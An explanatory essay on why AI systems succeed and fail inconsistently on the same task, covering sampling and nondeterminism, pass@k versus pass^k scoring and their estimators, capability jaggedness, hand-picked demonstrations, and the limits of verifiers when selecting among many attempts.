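# Peak versus reliable performance in judging uneven AI capabilities

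## Why an AI system can pass and fail the same task

An AI system given the same programming task ten times, with no memory of its earlier tries, may solve it six times and fail four times, even though neither the task nor the system has changed. Mixed results like these are ordinary, and they also occur in mathematics, customer service and data analysis.

An *attempt* is one complete run of a system on one task, started afresh. The *success probability*, written p, is the chance that a single attempt at a given task succeeds under fixed conditions. Six successes in ten attempts suggest a p of about 0.6, but this estimate is rough. If p is exactly 0.6, about one in three sets of ten attempts will contain either four or fewer successes, or eight or more. The value of p depends on both the system and the task, so the same system may have a p of 0.99 on one task and 0.02 on another.

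The conditions that must stay fixed include the wording of the instructions, the tools that the system can use, and any limit on time or length. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one language model on the same 1,319 mathematics problems with different limits on the length of its answers. The model got 0.08 percent of the problems right with a limit of eight tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word) and 93.18 percent with a limit of 1,024. The short limit cut off the answers before they reached a result, so the gap reflects different values of p rather than luck. Variation needs explaining here only when it remains under the same conditions.

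### Sampling and temperature

Most such systems are built around a large language model, a program that extends a text one token at a time. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands, and turns the scores into probabilities. Separate software, called the decoder, picks one token and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the calculation on the longer text.

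In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give a toy example in which a customer has asked for a refund and the model assigns probabilities to four next steps: 64 percent to looking up the order, 20 percent to passing the case to a human, 14 percent to asking a question and 2 percent to refusing. (In a real system, each step would take several tokens.) A decoder that always takes the most likely option will look up the order every time, while one that *samples*, or picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, will do something else 36 percent of the time.

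The *temperature* setting controls how much the less likely options count. In the same example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the top option's share from 64 to 87 percent, and raising the temperature to 2 lowers that share to 45 percent. The formula divides by the temperature, so it can't be used at zero, and software generally picks the most likely token every time at that setting.

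People choose some randomness because picking the most likely token at every step tends to make text repetitive and doesn't always solve problems better. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found that one coding model solved clearly fewer tasks at temperature zero than at its recommended setting, while another did about equally well at both.

The decoder takes its draws from a pseudo-random number generator, a routine that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. With the same seed, the same text and exactly the same arithmetic, a sampled answer will be identical on every run. An ordinary language model computes its probabilities by fixed steps, and chance enters only when the decoder picks from them. If sampling is a system's only source of variation, p is the share of all possible sequences of draws, weighted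 by how likely each one is, that end in success.

### How a small difference grows

In a chat, a different token often changes only the wording. It can matter much more in an *AI agent*, a system that uses a model to plan and take actions as well as to write. The model writes a command, and the software around it (the *scaffold*) runs the command and adds the result to the text the model uses to choose its next step. The cycle then repeats. A few tokens determine which file the agent opens, or whether a database search covers only active customers or pending ones too, and the result affects every later step.

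Bjarnason and colleagues gave an agent a small task in Django, a toolkit for building websites. The agent had to change the Paginator, the code that splits a long list into pages, so that a program could loop over the pages directly. In two attempts, the agent produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one attempt continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first attempt then searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program, so it failed. The second searched a whole directory, looked at the code more carefully, found the right place for the change and succeeded.

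The case doesn't quite establish that token 94 decided the outcome, because the two attempts differed in many ways after the split, any of which might have mattered more. To isolate the effect of the opening, someone would have to restart the agent many times from each of the two phrases and compare how often it succeeded. Splits this early are also usual. For one of the models in the same experiment, two attempts at normal temperature typically differed by the fifth token. Attempts with the same outcome also diverge early, so a difference in wording doesn't by itself indicate a problem.

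Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify the effect, because each difference affects everything after it. That seems plausible, but a longer task also gives an agent more chances to run a test, see that something has broken and go back to fix it. Which effect is stronger presumably depends on the task, particularly on whether mistakes show up while there is still time to fix them.

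### Variation at temperature zero

The different results in the Django case are puzzling because both attempts ran at temperature zero, with the decoder taking the most likely token at each step.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the usual cause to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and the same happens when it adds the other 4. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,230 gives 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. A language model performs a vast number of such sums for every token.

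Rounding makes results vary only when the order of the additions changes. The order changes because a server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware divides up the sums. Identical batches give identical results, but users can't control how busy the server is, so the same question can get slightly different arithmetic at different times. Thinking Machines contrasts this with a popular explanation, that the order depends on which part of the processor finishes first. That can happen in some programs, but not in the usual calculations of a language model.

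Most of these differences are far too small to affect the output, except when the top two tokens are almost equally likely to come next. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", where a tiny change in the arithmetic changes the next word from "eggs" to "butter", and the model then continues from the changed text.

Engineers can remove much of this variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared answers at temperature zero across processor types, processor counts and batch sizes. The answers varied at the lower numerical precision common in practice, but hardly at all when the calculations kept more digits. Engineers can also rewrite the routines, as Thinking Machines describes, so that the order of the additions no longer depends on the batch.

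A system that always gave the same response to the same input would either always succeed or always fail on that input, so its p would be 1 or 0. It could still be fragile, because a harmless change in wording might turn success into failure. Chance would then enter through the choice of words instead of the sampling of tokens, and a user who could have phrased the request either way would be no better off.

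### Changing surroundings

An agent's environment can also change between attempts. A web page changes, someone updates a database, a service takes too long to respond, or a customer gives a different answer. Fixing the seed doesn't prevent any of this. Hydari and Iqbal recommend that testers freeze the environment or replay recorded responses, since otherwise the second run is not the same experiment as the first.

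The meaning of p, the probability of success, depends on whether the tester holds the agent's environment fixed. In a fixed environment, p is the chance of success in one particular state of the world, while on the live internet it also reflects chance variation in the surroundings, such as slow pages and stale records. Either can be the right thing to measure, as long as the two kinds of result aren't compared with each other.

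*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "consistency" for behaviour across repeated runs under identical conditions, and "robustness" for how well performance holds up when conditions change, such as when a tool fails or a date arrives in an unfamiliar format. The paper counts both as parts of "reliability", along with an agent's ability to tell when it is likely to fail and the severity of the harm when it does. In the narrower sense, reliability means repeated success at the same task.

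### Benchmarks, domains and jaggedness

A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of tasks with a fixed way of judging the results. SWE-bench Verified, the source of the Django task, contains 500 problems from real software projects and uses automated tests to check whether an agent has solved each one. A *domain* is a broader group of tasks that require related knowledge and skills, such as mathematics, programming or law. People often read a system's benchmark scores across several domains as a profile of what it can and can't do.

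AI capabilities tend to be uneven in ways that surprise people. The usual word for this is *jaggedness*, which means strong performance on some tasks or domains and weak performance on others that seem no harder. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues introduced the image in the September 2023 working paper *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They gave realistic work to 758 management consultants, some of whom had help from GPT-4, then a leading model. The model helped consultants invent and market a new product, but made them worse at a brand strategy case that required combining a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes. The "frontier" is the line between tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) adds that professionals have no obvious signal of which side they are on.

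The phrase "jagged intelligence" came a little later. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, used it in a July 2024 social media post to describe models that could solve complex mathematics problems yet get wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger. ADS-L's *Phrase*, a word-history note on a mailing list, suggests that the consultants' study probably inspired the coinage. Karpathy's complaint was partly that failures are hard to predict, since some things work, others fail badly, and "it's not always obvious which is which" (quoted in Metz, 2026, *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*). The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* draws a similar contrast with people, saying that someone who is good at one thing will often be good at similar things, but that this inference fails with AI systems.

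The examples have changed since then. In November 2026, Mollick tested Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, and reported in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the gaps were no longer simple errors or invented facts. The model wrote six working games for a tiny keyboard on its first try. It also rebuilt a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The scholarship held up, but the first version was a joyless course website with tests, and the second was a children's game. The model didn't detect either problem, so Mollick had to point them out. These gaps in taste and judgment are harder to measure than arithmetic errors.

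Nearly all of these descriptions treat jaggedness as fixed. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) makes this assumption explicit by comparing a model's knowledge to a bridge on unevenly spaced pylons, where the planks sag over the long gaps. The pylons don't move, so someone who learned their positions could cross safely. But one wrong answer about 9.11 and 9.9 doesn't show whether a model always gets the question wrong or gets it right nine times in ten. Likewise, a keyboard game that works on the first try doesn't show how often the model would succeed if asked again.

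An apparent gap between domains may be a stable difference or the luck of a single attempt. Suppose a system solves 60 percent of a set of mathematics problems. It may solve the same 60 percent every time, or it may have a success probability p of 0.6 on every problem. Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy alone can't distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. Telling them apart requires repeated attempts at the same tasks.

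The choice of score may also depend on the danger. A person who wants to do harm with an AI system can perhaps try a hundred times and keep the one result that works. That suggests measuring misuse risk with a score such as pass@k, which credits a task if at least one of k attempts succeeds. When an agent runs a company's payments with little supervision, every attempt takes effect, so a score such as pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed, seems more suitable for systems acting on their own. This pairing may be too simple, because a failed attempt can give a criminal away, and an agent that works all day has many chances to do something harmful once.

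## Ways to score repeated attempts

Suppose a tester runs a system ten times on each of a hundred tasks and marks each run as a pass or a failure. The tester could reasonably score the system by the average of all thousand results, the number of tasks it passed at least once, or the number it passed all ten times. These scores often differ widely, and they can rank two systems in opposite orders.

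*Pass@1* is the average success rate across all attempts, each scored separately. One attempt per task gives only a rough estimate of it. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks, an agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. They add that papers often report pass@1 from a single run and rarely mention how many runs were used.

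*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k*, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all k succeed. Both are averaged over tasks. In *best-of-n*, someone runs the system n times and keeps the output that a selection rule scores highest, so the result depends on the rule as well as the system. A *hand-picked demonstration* is an output someone chose to show because it was good, often without disclosing how many others there were.

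### The formulas for one task

If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all k succeed is p^k. Both equal p when k is 1, so pass@1 and pass^1 are the same. As k grows, the chance of at least one success approaches 1 and the chance that all k succeed approaches 0, unless p is 0 or 1.

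Some real values of p show how fast this happens. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 short problems with automated tests. They give the success probability for three of the problems, and the other columns here are calculated from the formulas.

| Problem | p | At least 1 of 10 | At least 1 of 100 | All 10 |
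|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to every number in a list | 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 34.9% |
| Add up the odd numbers in even positions | 0.17 | 84.5% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| Decode text scrambled in groups of three characters | 0.005 | 4.9% | 39.4% | under 0.1% |
| Average of the three | 0.358 | 63.1% | 79.8% | 11.6% |

Even on the easiest problem, where the model succeeds in nine attempts out of ten, it would complete ten attempts without a failure only about a third of the time.

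The formulas assume that attempts are independent. This is reasonable if each attempt starts from scratch, but not if the agent can read notes from its earlier attempts or if a server fault ruins several attempts at once.

They also assume one fixed setting. For a small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, which they attribute to the greater variety of answers at high temperatures. Suppose a higher temperature lowers p from 0.9 to 0.7 on an easy problem and raises it from 0.001 to 0.02 on a hard one. The average success rate for single attempts falls, but the chance of solving the hard problem at least once in 100 attempts rises from about 10 to 87 percent. Two scores that are each reported at their best temperature therefore describe two differently configured systems.

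### Estimating the scores

Nobody knows p exactly, so testers have to estimate these scores from n attempts with c successes. For pass@k, they could make exactly k attempts at each task and check whether any succeeded, but the answer would depend heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead made 200 attempts per problem and worked out how likely a random draw of k of them would be to include a success. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. There are C(n, k) possible draws, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures, so the estimate for one task is

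1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k together with a benchmark of simulated customer service. Their estimate uses the draws that contain only successes:

C(c, k) / C(n, k).

For example, with three successes in ten attempts and k = 2, there are 45 possible pairs of attempts. Of these, 21 contain only failures and 3 contain only successes, so the estimates are 53.3 percent for pass@2 and 6.7 percent for pass^2.

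Both formulas are *unbiased*, meaning that if the tester repeated the whole experiment many times, the estimates would average to the true value. The more obvious shortcut of replacing p with c/n is biased. Suppose a task has a p of 0.5 and the tester makes only two attempts. The true chance of at least one success is 75 percent, and the true chance of two is 25 percent. Both attempts fail a quarter of the time, one succeeds half the time, and both succeed a quarter of the time. The formula from Chen and colleagues gives 0, 100 and 100 percent in these cases, for a weighted average of 75 percent. The shortcut gives 0, 75 and 100 percent, for a weighted average of 62.5 percent. For two successes, the formula from Yao and colleagues averages to the correct 25 percent, while the shortcut averages to 37.5 percent.

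The shortcut makes peak performance look worse than it is and reliability look better. Chen and colleagues found that some error remained in pass@k even when n was more than five times k. This error also makes a system seem to improve when the tester only runs it more often.

An unbiased estimate can be very inaccurate. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts. It calculates a pass^8 of 2.2 percent and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. The arithmetic is right, since C(8, 8) / C(10, 8) is 1/45. But if the agent's true success rate is 0.8, the chance of eight straight successes is 0.8^8, or 16.8 percent, which is more than seven times as high.

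With ten attempts and k = 8, the formula can produce only four values: 0 percent for seven successes or fewer, 2.2 percent for eight, 20 percent for nine and 100 percent for ten. An agent with a p of exactly 0.8 will get these values about 32, 30, 27 and 11 percent of the time. Its scores will average 16.8 percent, the true chance of eight straight successes, but only the 20 percent score is close to that. Eight successes in ten are compatible with any p from about 0.49 to 0.94 (the usual 95 percent interval), so the true chance of eight straight successes could be anywhere from 0.3 to about 60 percent.

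The same problem affects the results that Agarwal and colleagues report for a real customer-support agent. They ran it 16 times with each of several simulated personalities. On a task about refund eligibility, pass^1 ranged from 0.88 to 0.94 and pass^8 from 0.23 to 0.50. The lowest scores correspond to 14 successes and the highest to 15, so one more success more than doubled pass^8.

Averaging over many tasks greatly reduces the error in these scores. With ten attempts per task and a p of 0.8, the typical error in pass^8 is about 30 percentage points for a single task, but about 3 for the average of a hundred such tasks. Making more attempts also reduces the error. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a study of models that don't write strictly from left to right, recommends making two to four times as many attempts as the k in pass@k. By that rule, ten attempts would support a k of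 at most about 5.

### Different formulas under the same name

The noise is one reason some researchers prefer the biased shortcut for pass^k. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims, with 20 attempts at each task. The unbiased formula gives zero whenever there are fewer than k successes, so for k = 20 it gives 19 successes the same score as none. Li and colleagues therefore used (c/n)^k, which gives 35.8 percent for 19 successes in 20. They also count technical faults as failures, so under the unbiased formula one dropped connection could reduce an otherwise perfect score on a task to zero.

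The choice of formula noticeably affects the score. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 128 of the 507 tasks on all 20 attempts, so its pass^20 is 25.2 percent by the unbiased formula, whereas Li and colleagues report 30.6 percent.

The explainer *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025) defines pass^k as (c/n)^k and doesn't mention the unbiased formula. The two formulas nearly agree for 70 successes in 100 attempts with k = 3, giving 34.3 and 33.9 percent. For 7 successes in 10 with the same k, they give 34.3 and 29.2 percent, and for 8 in 10 with k = 8, they give 16.8 and 2.2 percent. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of software tasks on which all three attempts pass. This is the unbiased formula with n equal to k, so each task contributes either 0 or 100 percent.

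*SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, uses another variant, pass^3 divided by pass@1. The ratio shows how much of the average success rate remains when all three attempts must succeed, but a system that always solves the same 10 percent of tasks and always fails the rest gets a perfect 1. Because so many variants are in use, a pass^k figure means little unless the report also gives the formula, the value of k and the number of attempts per task.

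### Two domains with the same average

Scores on a set of tasks depend on how p varies from task to task as well as on its average. Suppose p is 0.5 on every task in domain A. In domain B, p is 1 on half the tasks and 0 on the rest. In domain C, p is 0.9 on half the tasks and 0.1 on the rest.

| Domain | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: p = 0.5 on every task | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
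| B: p = 1 on half, p = 0 on half | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| C: p = 0.9 on half, p = 0.1 on half | 50% | 82.6% | 17.4% |

Two runs can distinguish A from B, but one can't. A second run would give exactly the same results in B, whereas about half the tasks in A would change result. A user can learn which tasks to give the system in B, but not in A, where every task is equally uncertain. In A, however, ten tries at a task will nearly always produce a success.

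A and B are the two extremes. Any set of tasks with a pass@1 of 50 percent must have a pass@10 between 50 and 99.9 percent and a pass^10 between 0.1 and 50 percent. Raising the average pass@1 to the power k therefore gives the correct pass^k only if every task has the same p, as in A. In B, it gives a pass^10 of 0.1 percent instead of 50. In the retail part of τ-bench, GPT-4o had a pass@1 of about 61 percent. The eighth power of that is 1.9 percent, but Yao and colleagues measured a pass^8 of about 25 percent, so the tasks must have differed a lot in difficulty.

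Some real systems differ in a similar way to A and B. In tests by Li and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the Chinese model Kimi-K3 had almost the same pass@1, at 58.3 and 57.4 percent. Kimi-K3 scored much higher than Astra on pass@20 (94 percent to 71 percent) but much lower on pass^20 (18 percent to 47 percent).

Rankings can also reverse when one system is much better on average. Suppose a long-shot system has a 5 percent chance of solving any task on each attempt, while a steady system always solves 60 percent of the tasks and never solves the rest. With one attempt per task, the steady system scores 60 percent and the long-shot system is expected to score 5 percent. The steady system stays at 60 percent on both pass@k and pass^k for every k. The long-shot system's expected pass@k rises with k, overtaking the steady system at k = 18 and reaching 99.4 percent at k = 100. On pass^k,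 the long-shot system falls further behind, to 0.25 percent at k = 2.

Someone who can easily check a hundred answers and recognise a right one should choose the long-shot system, while someone who will act on the first answer should choose the steady one. A leaderboard that shows only pass@1 would lead both to choose the steady system.

### Best-of-n and graded outputs

Pass@k is a special case of best-of-n. As Chen and colleagues point out, it measures the result of picking the best of k attempts with advance knowledge of the tests. No other selection rule can score higher. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7 percent of the problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem and the tests used to choose among them, it solved 77.5 percent, which is its pass@100. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the program whose tokens had the highest average probability under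 the model, it solved 44.5 percent.

This weaker rule was tried because a tool that completes code as a programmer types usually has no tests to run and should show one suggestion rather than a hundred.

Many outputs, such as essays, designs and business plans, don't simply pass or fail, and a judge might mark them out of 100 instead. If the marks for repeated attempts at the same task follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the expected best of n attempts is

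mean + d × standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures the spread of the marks, and d depends only on n. For n = 10, d is about 1.5. It is about 2.5 for n = 100 and 3.2 for n = 1,000, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds less than the one before.

Because d multiplies the spread, selection raises scores most on tasks where the system is erratic. Suppose a system averages 60 marks for legal memos, with a standard deviation of 5, and 50 marks for short stories, with a standard deviation of 15. The best of ten attempts will average about 68 marks for memos and 73 for stories, and the best of a hundred about 73 and 88. Someone who saw only the best outputs would conclude that the system was better at stories than at memos. Among the worst of ten, the memos are ahead by a wider margin, averaging about 52 marks to the stories' 27.

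These numbers depend on the judge correctly identifying the best attempt and on the bell curve holding far from the average, where there is little data to check it. Marks are also capped at 100, which limits the gains for a system that already does well.

### What the scores are for

Chen and colleagues defend pass@k by comparing it with how programmers work. A programmer tries an approach, runs the tests, fixes the bugs and tries again. Generating many programs and keeping one that passes roughly imitates this. The comparison may understate the system's ability, since a programmer learns from each failure while the system makes each attempt independently. Yao and colleagues agree that pass@k suits tasks with good checks, where more computing power gives the system more chances to find a solution.

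"τ-bench: A Benchmark for Tool-Agent-User Interaction in Real-World Domains" proposed pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, for work such as customer service that requires consistent behaviour over a very large number of conversations. In the benchmark, a second language model plays the customer and may phrase the same request differently each time, so pass^k reflects variation in the customer's wording as well as in the agent's behaviour.

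*Pass@k vs Pass^k* makes a similar case with an airline agent that handles 70 percent of rebooking requests correctly. Its pass@3 is about 97 percent, but its pass^3 is only 34.3 percent, and the article warns that more than half of customers might need human help when the agent handles several requests. That would be true if each customer made three requests, but if each makes one, 30 percent will need help, regardless of how many requests the agent handles in total. To decide how many staff to hire, an airline therefore needs pass@1. Pass^k is useful when a single failure spoils the whole series.

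Reading pass^k as the experience of several customers in a row can also mislead, because it measures repeats of the *same* task and different customers usually want different things. In domain B, pass^8 is 50 percent. But if eight customers bring eight randomly chosen tasks, each has an even chance of bringing an impossible one, so all eight will be satisfied only 0.4 percent of the time. For a random mixture of requests, the right calculation is pass@1 to the power k, even though it gives the wrong answer for pass^k.

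Pass@1 remains the main score for comparing agents in τ-bench, and it is the natural one for a user who asks once and accepts the result. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend also reporting pass@k and pass^k, as optimistic and pessimistic bounds on performance. These bounds hold only for the chosen k, because more attempts can raise the optimistic bound and lower the pessimistic one.

### Hand-picked demonstrations

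A company that shows off one impressive output is reporting a best-of-n result without stating n. The audience learns only that at least one attempt succeeded, and how much that tells them depends on the number of attempts.

Suppose a viewer wants to know whether a system is good at a task (p = 0.5) or poor at it (p = 0.01). Before the demonstration, the viewer considers the two equally likely.

| Attempts made | Chance of a success to show if p = 0.5 | Chance of a success to show if p = 0.01 | Viewer's new probability that the system is good |
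|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 98% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9.6% | 91% |
| 1,000 | about 100% | about 100% | 50% |

If the company made one attempt, the success is strong evidence of a good system, because a poor one would rarely have managed it. In a thousand attempts, even a poor system would almost certainly succeed at least once, so the viewer learns almost nothing about which of the two it is. A viewer who considers 1, 10 and 1,000 attempts equally likely should be about 69 percent confident that the system is the good one.

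The calculation can also give a lower bound on p. With one attempt, a success would be surprising (less than a 5 percent chance) if p were below 0.05. With ten attempts the bound drops to about 0.005, and with a thousand to about 0.00005. Even a bound that low can be useful. Random typing wouldn't produce a coherent page in a trillion tries, so one coherent page shows that something better than random typing produced it, whether or not that amounts to an ability.

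In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text for its time. OpenAI disclosed that it had picked one famous early sample from ten tries. The prompt was the opening of a news story in which scientists find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued the story with a Dr. Pérez, who describes the animals' dialect and suspects that they came from Argentina.

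That puts the unicorn story in the middle row of the table. It was good evidence that GPT-2 could write a story like it fairly often, but poor evidence of how good a typical attempt was, since the best of ten should be about 1.5 standard deviations above average. The number of tries also doesn't show how many of the other nine were good. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gives a rough general rate. It reports that a good sample took "a few tries", that about half the samples were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, and that the model could do badly on technical ones.

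OpenAI's staff also chose which samples to publish. In a footnote, OpenAI admitted that this involved "some meta-cherry-picking" but argued that the samples were "not too unrepresentative". If the staff had tried twenty story openings, ten times each, and published only the best result, it would have been the best of 200 attempts rather than 10. Outsiders couldn't tell from the published stories how many openings the staff had tried. In May 2019, OpenAI released about 250,000 outputs for each version and setting of the model so that other researchers could study GPT-2's unselected writing.

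## How a correct answer is picked out from many attempts

A user who runs a system a hundred times usually wants only one answer. Pass@k measures how often this user would get a right answer with a *perfect verifier*, a check that accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. Few users have such a verifier, and a weaker way of choosing can lose much of the benefit of repeated attempts, as it did with Codex.

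Producing a right answer and selecting it are separate problems. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the chance of success as the chance that at least one attempt is right, multiplied by the chance that the verifier then picks a right one. Researchers who study selection often call the first factor, pass@k, *coverage*. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, define the *generation-verification gap* as coverage minus the success rate after selection. More attempts raise coverage but often widen the gap.

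### Ten thousand attempts per problem

The best-known measurements of this gap come from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*. They tested models on two sets of math word problems, a set of formal proofs, a set of competitive programming problems and a set of bugs in real software. They made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem, except for the software bugs. One of the models was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. On 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, its coverage rose from 82.9 percent with 100 attempts to 98.44 percent with 10,000, which is all but two of the problems.

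Those figures depend on an answer key. Brown and colleagues also tried three ways of choosing an answer without one: taking the most common final answer (*majority voting*), taking the answer that scored highest with a *reward model* (a model trained to rate answers), and weighting each vote by its reward model score. All three levelled off at around 100 attempts. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the largest improvement from any of them was from 40.50 to 41.41 percent.

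Majority voting levels off because, with enough attempts, it solves every problem on which the right answer is the most common one, and no others. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 35 percent of the time. The right answer may come out ahead by luck in ten attempts, but it almost never will in 10,000. Extra attempts mostly raise coverage by turning up rare right answers, which voting discards.

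The extra attempts did help on tasks with automatic checks. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open Chinese model, fixed 15.9 percent of the software faults with one attempt each and 56 percent with 250, when the best single-attempt system of the time fixed 43 percent. The 56 percent figure slightly overstates how well this would work in practice, because the benchmark's tests came with the real repairs, and a programmer with a new fault to fix wouldn't have those tests yet.

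The answer key was also wrong for one grade-school problem. Llama-3-8B-Instruct occasionally gave that wrong answer and got credit for it, while the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave it in 10,000 attempts and lost the point. When a key covers only the final answer, a model can also get credit for a lucky guess. Pythia-160M, a tiny model with a pass@1 of 0.27 percent on MATH, reached a coverage of 57 percent, and it's hard to believe that it reasoned its way to most of those answers. Lucky guesses are less of a worry for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, because Brown and colleagues read 105 of its credited solutions to the grade-school problems and found sound reasoning in 96.

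These scores are now out of date. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that o3-mini, a later OpenAI model, gets 94.4 percent of 500 MATH problems right on its first attempt. With that model, there is little need to choose among attempts on those problems, but picking out a correct answer is still a problem on any task hard enough that most attempts fail.

### Why more attempts stop helping

Suppose a verifier accepts a right answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, the *false acceptance rate*. An attempt is right and accepted with probability pa, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)b. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

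pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula because more attempts add right and wrong answers to the accepted answers in the same proportion. A user who picks an accepted answer at random therefore can't do better than this share.

If each attempt at a hard task has a 1 percent chance of being right (p = 0.01), and the verifier accepts every right answer and 5 percent of wrong ones, then the share of accepted answers that are right is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0495), or about 17 percent. Iyengar gives an exact formula for the chance of ending up with a right answer after N attempts, which multiplies this share by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt.

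| Attempts | At least one is right | The chosen answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 16.8% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 16.8% |

With ten attempts, the verifier is nearly as good as a perfect one. With a thousand attempts, the system has almost certainly produced a right answer, but the user will pick a wrong one five times out of six.

The same verifier looks excellent on an easier task where p is 0.5, because about 95 percent of the answers it accepts are right. Passing the check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by a/b, which is 20 here. Even odds on the easier task therefore become 20 to 1, while odds of 1 to 99 on the hard task become only 20 to 99. For 90 percent of accepted answers to be right on the hard task, the verifier could accept at most about one in 900 wrong answers.

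Rejecting right answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones. If b is zero and the verifier accepts only a tenth of right answers, the user needs about ten times as many attempts but still gets a right answer. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make this point about proof checkers in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*.

Many verifiers give a score instead of a verdict, so the user can raise the passing mark. This helps only if answers above the new mark are right more often than those just below it. *ROC-n-reroll* proves that accuracy on a given task depends on the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the passing mark changes. A verifier that scores poorly can even do harm when it guides attempts in progress. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that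 search guided by a verifier beats repeated sampling when attempts are few, but falls behind as attempts increase because the verifier ranks candidates wrongly.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

Software tests are the most familiar imperfect verifiers. Stroebl and colleagues measured how often incorrect programs pass them, using two programming benchmarks that each have an ordinary version and an extended one with many more tests. They generated at least 200 programs per task on one benchmark and 50 on the other, then ran the extended tests on the programs that passed the ordinary ones. The passing programs from weaker models were wrong more often. For some of the weaker models, a program that passed the ordinary tests was still less likely to be right than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so even unlimited attempts with those tests couldn't close the gap.

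They then scored the results with a penalty for mistakes. A correct program earned one point, a wrong one that passed the tests lost between zero and eight points, and finding no passing program earned nothing. Computing time was not counted. Even so, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it was zero for some weak models when the penalty was high. This follows from the formula. Easy tasks yield a passing program quickly, so the tasks that remain after many attempts are mostly those with a low p, and a program that passes on one of those is likely to be wrong. In the example with p = 0.01, passing programs are wrong about five times as often as they are right, so trying again loses points on average if the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a success.

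Iyengar reanalyzed the same data in October 2026 and found that, across 17 models, the wrong programs of stronger models passed the ordinary tests more often. The rate was 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B, an early small model, and 31 percent for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding by Stroebl and colleagues, though it looks like the opposite, because Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, while they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a strong model has a p of 0.9 and a weak one a p of 0.1, and their wrong programs pass at 31 and 1.5 percent. The strong model would write so many fewer wrong programs that about 97 percent of its accepted programs would be right, against 88 percent of the weak model's.

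That is a problem for anyone who measures a verifier once and keeps using it as models improve. Iyengar found a partial remedy for reward models. With 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from the stronger of two Llama models passed a fixed threshold more often than those from the weaker one, but adjusting the threshold separately for each model removed this pattern. The remedy doesn't apply to tests that only pass or fail, because they have no threshold to adjust.

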